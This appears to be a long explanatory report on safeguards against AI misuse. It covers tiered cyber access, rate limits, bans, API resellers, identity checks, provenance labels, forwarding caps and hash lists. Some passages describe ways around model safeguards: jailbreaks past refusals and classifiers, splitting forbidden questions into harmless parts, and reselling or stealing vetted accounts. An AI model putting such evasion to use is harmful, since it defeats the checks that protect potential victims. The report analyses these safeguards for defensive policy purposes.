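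A provider can also infer users' characteristics without asking them, as OpenAI does to decide which ChatGPT accounts probably belong to people under 18. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals OpenAI may use, including the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed. OpenAI also considers the age the user gave. Months of questions that stop during school hours may be better evidence of age than a single question about homework.

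If OpenAI's system predicts that a user is under 18, the company keeps the account open but reduces the user's exposure to graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role-play, among other things. Android Authority reports that OpenAI also treats users as under 18 when the system can't tell their age. An adult can correct a mistake by sending Persona a live selfie, an ID or both, depending on the country.

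An adult whose age the system misjudges loses some features but can get them back, which is much milder than a ban based on the same evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect but gives no error rate on its page. Users who don't want software to estimate their age from their behaviour may be able to opt out by verifying it, but they then have to give up some privacy by showing Persona their face or ID.

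### Different answers for different users

A provider that knows something about its users can give them different levels of access. OpenAI has done this for security work since February 2026 through Trusted Access for Cyber. By April it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

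OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the answers given to users with different levels of access. In one example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, to check that a fix has worked. For an ordinary user, the system either flags the chat and suggests applying for trusted access, or offers safer help, such as a program that looks for affected versions. For a vetted user, the same model writes the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

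The user then asks to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5 declines even for the vetted user and offers to help find which of the user's own systems are exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure, builds the tool and tests it on a local copy. OpenAI says trusted access doesn't permit stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. It holds vetted users to its ordinary usage policies.

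The company chose these examples, so they don't show how often the system refuses legitimate testers or helps criminals. They do show that vetting mostly changes which requests the model will answer. OpenAI didn't intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and trained it mainly to refuse fewer security requests. The public therefore uses a model with most of the same abilities, restricted by refusals and classifiers that a jailbreak could bypass. Giving the public a model trained on filtered data, as Rathi and Radford suggested, would avoid this, but the provider would have to maintain two models with different knowledge.

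Attackers also have reason to steal vetted accounts. From June 2026, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems provided this protection.

### The argument for tiered access

Tiered access is meant to distinguish a hired tester from an attacker when both send identical requests. Wybitul argues that verified credentials are much harder to fake than a claim in a prompt.

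Verification could also help when someone splits a forbidden question into several that seem harmless. A filter can refuse a request to help a virus escape the immune system, but it can't refuse every question about viral proteins without turning away students and researchers. If the provider reserves advanced virology for people with the right credentials, an unverified user can't get answers to the smaller questions either.

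Wybitul suggests starting with two levels. Most subjects would need no verification. Advanced biological engineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity beyond the basic textbooks would require an email address from a recognised institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. If the system classified an answer as restricted with high confidence, it would stop and tell the user which credentials they needed. In borderline cases, it would answer but keep a fuller record for later review. It would answer verified users and keep a record in case of an audit.

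In the earlier example of 990 testers and ten attackers, a filter that refuses everyone blocks all of both groups, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1. Suppose instead that vetting approves 891 testers and one attacker. The provider then blocks 90% of the attackers and 10% of the testers, and the ratio rises to 9. Refusing everyone is worthwhile only if the attackers would do more harm than the testers would do good. With vetting, the restriction is worthwhile if that harm is more than a ninth of the good.

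The improvement depends heavily on attackers failing the check. If four more of them get in through other people's accounts, the provider blocks only half, and the ratio falls to 5. Nobody has published the real numbers. In *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its most capable models for security work, OpenAI asks for extra identification and details of the applicant's professional use, but says it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

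Credentials are also more useful for judging some requests than others. A biologist's employer can confirm that the biologist studies viruses, which is most of what the provider needs to know about a question on viral proteins. A security tester's employer can confirm the tester's job, but whether an attack is legitimate depends on whether the target's owner has agreed to it, and a tester may have permission for one website but not another. OpenAI lists the user's identity, the target and the authorisation as separate things it needs more confidence in before it widens access. Confirming someone's job also doesn't show that they are honest.

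Someone also has to decide which credentials count. Wybitul's high-risk level would exclude independent researchers without institutional backing. OpenAI accepts individuals and wants to rely on objective criteria, because it doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But setting those criteria is itself a central decision, even if software applies them.

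The technical part of Wybitul's proposal is further from use than the vetting. A system has to recognise that an answer belongs to a restricted subject before it can ask for credentials. Existing output classifiers could do this, but a classifier less capable than the main model may miss content that the model can interpret. Wybitul would instead build a small module into the model and train it only on the restricted subject. The model would activate the module when an answer required that knowledge, which would trigger the credential check. Researchers have had promising results with this kind of training in smaller models, but nobody has shown that it works for this purpose in a large one. For now, tiered access is better seen as a way to make filters more precise than as the solution claimed in the paper's title.

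### Rate limits

Some misuse depends more on volume than on any particular answer. A rate limit applies regardless of content, so it also works against misuse made up of harmless-looking messages that a classifier would allow.

If a provider limits each account to 1,000 messages a day, a spammer who wants a model to write 1,000,000 a day needs 1,000 accounts. These cost $1,000 in total at $1 each, or $50,000 at $50 each. The identity check determines how much each additional account costs, so the limit hardly matters if signing up takes only a free email address.

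The total also depends on how long the accounts last:

cost per message = price of an account ÷ (daily limit × days before a ban)

The table applies this to 30 days of spamming, or 30 million messages.

| Price of an account | Time before a ban | Accounts needed | Total cost | Cost per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30 days | 1,000 | $1,000 | $0.03 |
| $1 | 1 day | 30,000 | $30,000 | $1.00 |
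| $50 | 30 days | 1,000 | $50,000 | $1.67 |
| $50 | 1 day | 30,000 | $1,500,000 | $50.00 |

In this example, banning $1 accounts within a day raises the spammer's total from $1,000 to $30,000, which is 60% of what $50 accounts that last a month would cost. A provider that doesn't want to ask everyone for a passport can therefore get some of the same protection by detecting abuse faster. Spam earns very little per message, so even a cost of a few cents can make it unprofitable, but a fraud that brings in thousands of dollars from one victim can remain profitable at much higher costs.

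Lowering the cap to 100 messages would also multiply the cost by ten, but a company that uses the model to answer customer emails would soon reach the cap. A provider can give such companies a higher cap once it knows who they are, which is another reason to combine identity checks with rate limits.

The cap does not prevent misuse that needs only one answer, such as one fake nude of a colleague or one useful instruction for making a poison. The school-trip fraudster could make a different recording for each of several hundred parents and stay well under 1,000 requests. Rate limits work best against misuse that depends on quantity, such as what Daepp and colleagues call AIPasta, the use of AI to write many variations of one political message so that they seem to come from different people.

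### Monitoring, warnings and bans

A provider can catch some lower-volume misuse by reading an account's requests together. Someone might first ask how to find a company's employees, then how its login page works, and later how to copy files without anyone noticing. Each question could be innocent on its own, but together they look like preparation for a break-in.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of its models, found that the most dangerous cyberattackers differed from others in the techniques they asked about, but not in whether they reached Claude through the API or a coding tool. The team expects techniques to become a weaker clue as more attackers use advanced ones, and thinks the software attackers build around the model will then be more revealing. It cites a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 as an early sign of this change, because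 the campaign's software linked the stages of an attack and carried them out with little human help. The campaign got the maximum risk score of 100.

That kind of monitoring requires the provider to see and keep what customers send. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI retains none of their data, and others reach its models through another company's platform. OpenAI warns that it may restrict its permissive security models in these cases. This monitoring conflicts with customer privacy, and a hospital or law firm may have good reasons to choose privacy.

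Even complete records cover only one provider. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may avoid Anthropic by using open models or another provider. Anthropic's data therefore probably understates what the most capable attackers do.

When monitoring detects possible misuse, a provider can respond in stages. When OpenAI flags a security question, it tells the user that they can rephrase it or apply for trusted access, which helps honest testers and warns anyone else that the question was flagged. The provider can then ask for ID, limit the account or close it. Starting with milder steps is useful because the evidence is often ambiguous, but it also gives a real attacker time to finish.

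Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day. The number of people involved may be much smaller, because someone who loses a free account can open another. A high total could even mean that bans aren't working and the same people keep coming back. The number of banned people who return would be a more useful figure, but a provider can estimate it only if it can recognise them.

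The fairness of a ban also depends on the appeal process. Anthropic lets users appeal through a form that opens only while they are logged in to the banned account. In one notice that a user made public, Anthropic said its automated systems had found many signals of policy violations and its staff had confirmed them, but it didn't name a violation. Giving details could teach misusers what to avoid, but without them an honest user can hardly contest the ban.

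### Access bought from someone else

All these measures assume that the account holder is the person using the model. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers were getting around them by buying access from resellers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a rise in these attacks since September. The NCSC attributed their low cost largely to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

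An attacker who buys access through a reseller avoids the safeguards that an account provides. The provider's records show the reseller, or the person whose identity the reseller used. Many customers' requests may appear in one account's history, which makes an attack harder to pick out. If the provider closes the account, the attacker loses perhaps a day's access and buys more. For the rate-limit calculation, this means attackers can buy accounts at a market price, and a stricter identity check helps only as far as it raises that price.

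Providers can still make the business harder. An account that seems to serve dozens of unconnected people stands out, and closing it cuts them all off. Requesting a live selfie months after sign-up can also help, because the person who opened the account may no longer be available to take it. But some legitimate companies also put many users behind one account, such as those whose apps run on someone else's model, so the provider needs to know which kind of customer it has.

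The NCSC didn't estimate how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models, so its warning doesn't show how much misuse better account checks could stop. Attackers who can no longer buy access may download a model instead. The agency was more confident that targets could defend themselves. It said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

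### Stored faces and lost anonymity

Identity checks also burden honest users, who have to hand over personal data. Under the privacy policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic may ask for a facial geometry template (measurements that software uses to compare faces) as well as the ID and selfie. If the template leaks, users can't change their face the way they could change a leaked password. SC Media notes that users had already criticised Persona's data retention rules and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

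Anthropic says that the images stay with Persona, that it doesn't train models on them, and that it can look at them when necessary, such as to review an appeal. Persona may use the data to provide the checks and to improve its fraud prevention. It must delete the data within limits that Anthropic sets but doesn't state on its help page. OpenAI does give a time limit for its age checks. It says Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age.

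Quickly deleting all the data from identity checks would reduce the harm from a leak, but a provider needs some record of the people it has checked to enforce a limit of one account per person or keep out someone it has banned. That record could be, for example, a coded form of the document number instead of a photograph.

Anyone who can obtain that record can also identify the user. Anthropic says it shares identity data with outsiders only where valid legal processes require it, but in a country where criticising the government is a crime, the government may be able to use such a process to identify dissidents. Daepp and colleagues recommend tying users to payment accounts, but they warn that governments could abuse such systems to suppress speech, and they want strict limits on who can see the data and when.

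Their interviews also show that legal fear strong enough to deter deceptive creators can interrupt the work of people who deceive nobody. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who founded an Indian company that makes synthetic media, stopped creating for a while after a deepfake of an actress led the prime minister to call for a ban. Jadoun later returned with a visible watermark and a public pledge of transparency.

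### Users who can't pass the check

Some people fail a check because they have no suitable document or the software makes a mistake. In the OpenAI forum post *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer reports submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account with an English name. The system found a mismatch and locked the process, so the developer couldn't try again with a passport. OpenAI says its staff can't manually override verification results. A failed applicant keeps their existing access, but a small developer who needs an advanced model may have no other way to get it from OpenAI.

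Nationality raises a harder problem. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia or China, and on 1 October 2026 users in Russia began to report blocked accounts. One had paid $200 a month for more than a year, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Later that month, Russians living abroad also reported suspensions. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen in New Zealand, where Claude is available, who lost access immediately after uploading a passport, two days after Anthropic had taken a subscription payment. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences.

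Anthropic has not confirmed the cause of the suspensions. Its published rules on supported regions don't mention citizenship, and some people with Chinese passports passed the check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone led to the suspensions. The timing suggests that nationality played a role, but if Anthropic mainly asks for ID from accounts it has already flagged, some of these users would have lost access whatever passport they held.

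Besides restricting users by location, the company's rules exclude companies registered in an unsupported region, their employees, even those working abroad, and companies controlled by people or organisations from such regions. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) showed that the rule on employees, which Russian media reported as a new ban in November, had applied since the year before. An emigrant who still works remotely for a Moscow company could therefore break the rules from New Zealand, but the reports don't show that the suspended user did.

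If nationality did play a part, the check was poorly targeted. The state that issued a passport is weak evidence of whether its holder means harm, and many Russians abroad left because they oppose their government. A misuser with money can buy access from a reseller, but an honest emigrant with one passport has no other to show. The users in Meduza's report couldn't tell whether they had broken a rule or been flagged by mistake, and at least one had already appealed without success.

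## Provenance labels from generator to viewer

Provenance metadata is stored in the file itself, so in principle anyone who receives a picture can check which tool made it, even though they can't see the provider's account records. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a photorealistic picture of a flooded railway station, crops it in an editing program and posts it on Instagram during a storm. Whether viewers learn that the picture is synthetic depends on OpenAI, the maker of the editing program and Instagram.

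### How the picture gets its record

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes OpenAI and Meta. It calls its records Content Credentials. According to C2PA, the generator first writes a list of statements about the file. For the station picture, one statement contains a standard code for media made by a trained model, and others can give the tool and the date. The generator then computes a hash, a short string of characters that would be different if a single pixel changed. It adds the hash to the record and signs it all with a private key, which OpenAI keeps secret. Other software can check the signature with a matching public key but can't use that key to sign anything.

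If the editing program supports the standard, it adds a second record and signs it with its own key. This record has entries for opening and cropping the picture, a link to the first record and a new hash. C2PA's guidance recommends adding a signed record only at significant moments, such as when the user exports the picture, because signing takes time and computing power. A program that doesn't support the standard doesn't record the crop. If the user later opens the picture in a program that does support it, the new signer vouches for the result, including the unrecorded crop.

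Instagram then reads the record or discards it, and the viewer sees either a label or an ordinary post.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record, and that nobody has changed the record or the picture since. But anyone can create a key, so checking software also looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, distinguishes trusted records from merely valid ones and warns against relying on invalid ones.

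*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, points out a gap in the guarantee about the picture. The hash leaves out some parts of the file, so someone could alter those parts unnoticed. C2PA's guidance on video tells developers never to leave out anything that affects what people see or hear. The critics want the hash to cover everything, including any other metadata in the file.

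A signature doesn't prove that a picture is true. A real photograph of a station that flooded in 2019 can have a flawless record and still mislead people if someone posts it as tonight's news. An article about flood planning can use the ChatGPT picture, with an equally good record, as an illustration without misleading anyone. According to the critique, C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers. C2PA's own explainer is more careful, giving "Maybe" as the answer to whether people should distrust media without a record.

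Someone can also replace an honest record with a misleading one. C2PA's guidance gives the example of a man who puts his own record on an old video of civil unrest and presents it as recent. His signature is valid, but a news producer can still catch him if the original record is in an online store, because software can match the two videos by content and show that the original record is years older.

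### Why two companies share the work

OpenAI can record the station picture's origin with almost no extra work because its model has just made the picture. Instagram would have to infer the origin from the pixels, using detectors that make mistakes. But only Instagram can show viewers a label, because it controls the feed where they will see the picture. Viewers therefore learn nothing about the origin unless OpenAI records it and Instagram displays it.

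Records also get lost between the generator and the viewer. A screenshot copies the picture without its metadata, and converting or resizing the file can remove the metadata too. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the reason for pairing the C2PA record with a SynthID watermark, which survives more changes but holds much less information. If only the watermark is left, a checker may not be able to tell which model made the picture or when.

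Software can also use a watermark to recover a lost record. In one arrangement that C2PA recommends, the watermark contains an identification number, and the creator chooses to keep a copy of the record in an online store. Software reads the number from a screenshot and fetches the copy. Because someone could copy the watermark onto another picture, the record can include a fingerprint of the original picture for comparison.

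### What platforms promise

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the public rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Of these platforms, 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content and 18 covered disclosure or labels. Thirteen said they added labels automatically, and nine described looking for signals that generators had embedded in files. Only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when their own work was wrongly labeled.

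The platforms also defined "AI-generated" differently. TikTok's definition covered anything that machine learning had generated or modified, while Pixiv's covered only works in which AI did all or most of the production. A photograph edited with AI to remove a lamp post would meet TikTok's definition but not Pixiv's.

Fourteen platforms had rules about users disclosing AI content. When users failed to disclose it, most platforms did no more than add the label, but five threatened penalties for repeated non-disclosure. Such rules mainly affect honest creators, and even they may have a reason not to disclose, since some studies have found that people engage less with labelled posts.

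### What platforms do

Gao and colleagues studied written rules, which can differ from what platforms do. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested five platforms in 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos. The platforms labeled only 169, about a third. An Adobe executive who works on C2PA told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

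Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten generators for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), though not every platform could take every file. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled in Rijsbosch and colleagues' test, September 2026 |
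|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |

Many of the failures in March came from companies using different metadata. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta AI recorded the origin of its pictures in ordinary photo metadata, which Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Google and OpenAI used C2PA records, which LinkedIn read but Instagram apparently did not. Pinterest looked for both kinds but missed Google's more complex version of the C2PA record. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata.

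In September, Instagram labelled everything the researchers had made with Google's and OpenAI's tools, so part of its improvement is probably real. But YouTube, which had labelled all of OpenAI's content in March, missed the one OpenAI video in the September test. Of the 23 uploads that platforms failed to label, 18 contained a signal that free checking tools could find.

The researchers then downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers could still detect. This supports pairing metadata with a watermark. It also means someone who saves the station picture from one platform and posts it on another will usually pass it on without its record. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a new record of its own label.

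These uploads were an easy test because nobody had tried to hide where the files came from. To study posts already in circulation, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and for some terms about AI, then examined 500 of the posts by hand. The searches on sensitive subjects turned up 43 deepfakes, meaning synthetic content that could pass for genuine, and only 14 had a label. The sample is small, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. Some labels are also easy to overlook because they appear only in the post's description, as 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's did in the wider collection of posts.

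A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real. If 100 of every 1,000 realistic pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels 33 of those and no others, then 67 of the 967 unlabelled pictures are AI-generated, or about 7%. The missing label lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 10% to 7%. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) likewise concludes that the absence of a label doesn't justify treating content as free of AI. It proposes that platforms also show viewers a creator's record of honest disclosure.

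### What labels do to belief

Viewers seem to read more into labels than this. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge whether claims in social media posts were true. AI-generated and human-made images each accompanied both true and false claims. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong or missing.

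Labels helped people reject false claims with AI-generated images, but only slightly. Participants judged these claims correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. The labels also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated ones.

Overall, the people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.41 on a standard measure of this ability, where zero means guessing, and the group without labels scored 0.47. The difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers had also written their own true captions for the AI-generated images, because they couldn't find enough real posts of that kind.

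The participants appear to have treated the label as a judgement about whether the claim was true. During the storm, a label on the ChatGPT picture might therefore make the 2019 photograph more believable, because it has no label. Earlier research found a similar effect with fact-checkers' warnings, which led people to assume that posts without a warning had passed a check. Better detection wouldn't solve this, since a platform that correctly labelled every AI-generated picture would still leave the 2019 photograph unlabelled.

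The evidence on text is different. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of UK adults thought an article less accurate when it had an AI label, but the label had little other effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. A label probably matters more on a picture that serves as evidence of an event than on an argument, which people can judge without knowing who wrote it.

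### OpenAI's verification tool

A viewer who sees no label can look for the signals directly. In May 2026, OpenAI opened a public web page that checks uploaded images for OpenAI's C2PA record and watermark. In July, the company added audio and an API that lets newsrooms and platforms build the check into their own software. The check now covers PDFs too. OpenAI says it doesn't store uploaded files unless the law requires it to.

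A positive result indicates that an OpenAI tool probably processed the file, but not how much the tool changed it. A real photograph of the station that a journalist cleaned up in ChatGPT could contain the same watermark as a generated one. A negative result is even less informative, because the picture may be older than OpenAI's marks, may have lost them, or may come from another company's model. The page therefore gives no conclusion in that case.

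In the school-trip case, a parent could upload the voice message to OpenAI's page. If the fraudster had used OpenAI's audio tools, the page might detect the watermark, especially in a clip of 10 to 60 seconds. If the fraudster had used another company's tool, the parent would get the same result as for a genuine recording of the head teacher. Mistral also combines C2PA metadata with watermarks, but it has its own page. A parent who doesn't know which tool made a recording can't tell which company's page to try. C2PA records avoid this problem because any compatible software can read them.

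OpenAI lets newsrooms, fact-checkers and regulators apply to make more checks than the standard limit allows. The programme currently excludes commercial fraud prevention, so a bank that wanted to check thousands of recordings would have to stay within the standard limit.

Text pasted into a message has no file to hold metadata, so identifying its source depends entirely on the watermark. OpenAI has watermarked ChatGPT's text in the EU since October to comply with the law there. Before OpenAI strengthened the watermark in languages where detection was weaker, its detector caught 69.0% of marked samples in Spanish but only 42.2% in Romanian, when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. The public can't use the detector, but research and academic institutions can apply for access.

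### Names in the file

OpenAI's signals contain no details about the user or the prompt. People who take real photographs and videos may be more exposed, because their cameras and editing programs can also write provenance records. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) warns that governments could misuse these records and that badly designed software could accidentally reveal people's identities. It considers journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers among those most at risk.

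WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* describes seven scenarios. In one, which Techdirt quotes at length, a filmmaker's distributors require her to use software that supports C2PA. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that prevents this is in a menu she has never opened. When she anonymously sends a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers, the file identifies her.

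A government could also require journalists to register their identities before their work can carry a verified record, without changing the standard. Viewers face a risk too, because checking a file can leave a trace of who looked at it. WITNESS wants safeguards in place before provenance records become widespread, but it doesn't oppose the records, which one of its managers called "a key tool for reclaiming trust".

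The standard already offers some privacy protection. Its core rules don't require a creator's name. Since version 2.0, according to C2PA, they have covered the software and devices that sign records, and anyone who adds an identity can use a pseudonym or remain anonymous. Developers can also encrypt parts of a record or let users remove them. In C2PA's example, a human rights group removes the details of the person who filmed police violence, and a court can still verify the footage.

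*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes ways to sign a picture so that viewers can verify which news agency took it but nobody, including the agency, can identify the photographer. In Paquin's example, a photographer who took a picture of human rights abuses wants to stay anonymous. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a government might force it to disclose the name.

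The World Privacy Forum notes that some people want their identity in the record to assert their rights over their work, so leaving names out of every record would be simpler but wouldn't suit everyone. Software makers and their users therefore have to decide whether to include them. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, strongly encourages developers to let creators control what a record includes. The filmmaker's software gave her that control, but she didn't know it. Leaving her name out by default would have protected her better. No default setting would help if a government made names compulsory.

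Platforms that strip metadata may accidentally protect some people by keeping their names from the public. Rijsbosch and colleagues want platforms to keep provenance signals so that more viewers see labels. Platforms could keep the entry about AI and remove the creator's name, but they would have to remove it before anyone else could download the file.

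## Platforms and messaging services

A platform can slow the spread of an image without knowing where it came from. Caps on forwarding and lists of known abuse images work the same way whether an image came from ChatGPT, an open-weight model with no safeguards, or a camera.

Platforms and messaging services also have evidence that AI providers lack, such as how many people a post has reached, whether the same file keeps reappearing, and whether fifty accounts praising one candidate were all created on the same afternoon. Most propagandists and fraudsters also need an audience, which AI can't generate. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, as saying that AI helps these operations produce and translate more material but doesn't solve their main problem, distribution.

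### Caps on sending and forwarding

A service can limit how many strangers a new account may contact. If the limit were 20 a day, the school-trip fraudster would need 15 phone numbers to reach 300 parents in one day. A real teacher with a new phone would face the same limit, so the service would have to raise it for accounts that behave normally.

In October 2025, WhatsApp was testing a monthly limit for all accounts on messages to strangers who don't reply, with a warning as the sender gets close to it (MacRumors, *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam*, 2025). The limit works better against bulk advertising than against convincing fraud, because messages that get a reply don't count. If a fraudster posed as someone's child and sent the parent details of a new bank account, the message would no longer count once the parent wrote back to ask about it.

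Forwarding caps limit how many chats a recipient can forward a message to at once. WhatsApp first tested a limit of five chats in India and, after a six-month trial, extended it to everyone, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding*. WhatsApp later reported that its early limits had reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%. In April 2020, it limited messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time. Later that month, WhatsApp said the number of such messages had fallen by 70%, according to The Star's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%* (2020).

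Both figures come from the company and count messages regardless of whether they are false. NDTV made the same point about the 70% drop. The cap applies to hoaxes and prayers alike, and WhatsApp acknowledged that people also forward useful information and had used the app to organise public support for health workers.

*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) examined how much forwarding limits can slow the spread of misinformation. The researchers collected images from about 6,500 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around election time and mapped which groups had members in common. They then simulated a message spreading through this network like an infection. Limits on forwarding slowed it roughly tenfold, and a limit of five chats delayed it up to a hundredfold compared with WhatsApp's original limit of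 256. But a sufficiently contagious message still reached the whole network.

A tighter forwarding cap slows a hoax, but the hoax keeps growing as long as each sender produces more than one other. WhatsApp groups at the time held at most 256 people. If someone forwarded a hoax to five full groups, with 1,280 members in all, and 1% of them forwarded it in turn, there would be about 13 new senders. With a cap of 20 chats there would be about 51, and with a cap of one there would be two or three. Even with a cap of one, the hoax would die out only if fewer than one recipient in 256 passed it on.

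Delay can still help, because people lose interest. About 80% of the images in the study circulated for no more than two days. In India, however, content reached 60% of users within 200 minutes in one version of the simulation, even with the five-chat forwarding limit. The cap on group size prevented groups as large as some on Reddit, which had around 100,000 members, but some Indian users belonged to more than 300 WhatsApp groups and could carry a message from one to the next. The study covered only public groups, whereas most WhatsApp conversations are private.

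### Accounts that act together

Because caps apply to one account at a time, someone with hundreds of accounts can spread posts across them without exceeding any cap. Platforms therefore look for accounts that seem to be working together, and timing is one clue. In Melo and colleagues' Indian data, more than half of the repeat posts of an image came within ten minutes of the previous one, compared with a fifth in Brazil and Indonesia. The researchers also examined the posts by hand and found more automated, spam-like behaviour in India.

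Identical wording is another clue, but AIPasta has made it less useful. An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that fact-checkers notice when posts promoting a hashtag look alike, and that ChatGPT gave the captions more variety than a hired writer could. People still did much of the posting because labour in India was cheap. Ferrara (2026) writes in *The Generative AI Paradox* that defenders once had to find a small number of fakes and now face a stream of plausible variations from coordinated accounts on several platforms.

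An account's behaviour over time is harder to disguise. Ethan Tu, who founded Taiwan AI Labs and the Taiwanese forum PTT, became suspicious of accounts that were arguing on PTT and, at the same time, in English in the United States. He thought real Taiwanese users couldn't have translated so quickly and well. This clue will weaken as more ordinary people use AI to translate their posts. In India, someone who had hired an operation to post supportive comments discovered that the same accounts had previously posted for the party she opposed. Daepp and colleagues want platforms to show readers more of an account's history, in a form that its owner can't easily manipulate.

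Genuine groups can also look coordinated. If a trade union asks its members to post about a strike at noon, hundreds of similar messages will appear within minutes. A platform that isn't sure whether such posts are genuine can downrank them, showing them to fewer people or lower in the feed. Wrongly downranking a post does less damage than wrongly deleting it, but the person who posted it may never find out and so can't appeal. Daepp and colleagues warn against downranking posts simply because AI made them, since this would also affect parodies and openly artificial campaign material. Melo and colleagues suggest temporary limits on forwarding suspicious content and on forwarding by suspicious users, especially during elections.

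### How hash matching works

Platforms have to remove images of child sexual abuse, not just slow their spread. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images online, keeps a list that lets platforms recognise known ones automatically. IWF's *All-time hash data* explains how it makes the list. An assessor decides whether an image shows child sexual abuse and grades its severity, and another team checks the quality of these assessments. Software turns the file into a hash, the same kind of digital fingerprint that C2PA records use. The IWF then shares the hash with companies and the police.

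A platform that uses the list computes the hash of each uploaded file and checks it against the list. If the hash matches, the platform can block the upload before any user sees it, and no moderator has to view the image again. At the end of 2025, the list held 3,224,085 hashes, and 54 IWF members subscribed to it.

An ordinary hash matches only exact copies. Sexton (2026), the IWF's chief technology officer, explains in *Separating fact from fiction* that perceptual hashes, such as those made by PhotoDNA, can still recognise an image after someone has cropped or resized it. Because the software looks for close matches, the platform must decide how close is close enough, and a looser setting produces more false matches.

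Neither kind of hash can identify a newly generated image, because it isn't a copy of anything on the list. Its hash can go on the list only after someone reports the image or an analyst finds it, and an assessor grades it. Platforms can then block it as easily as a photograph. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that UK law treats AI images indistinguishable from photographs the same way as real ones, and that they go on the same hash list.

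Human assessors can't work as fast as a generator. The IWF assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025, or about 1,400 a day. One computer that made a picture every ten seconds would produce 8,640 a day. The list of known files can detect old files that offenders keep sharing, but offenders can avoid it by making new files faster than assessors can add them.

The IWF's counts suggest that newly generated material is increasing. In 2025, it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the number of videos depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

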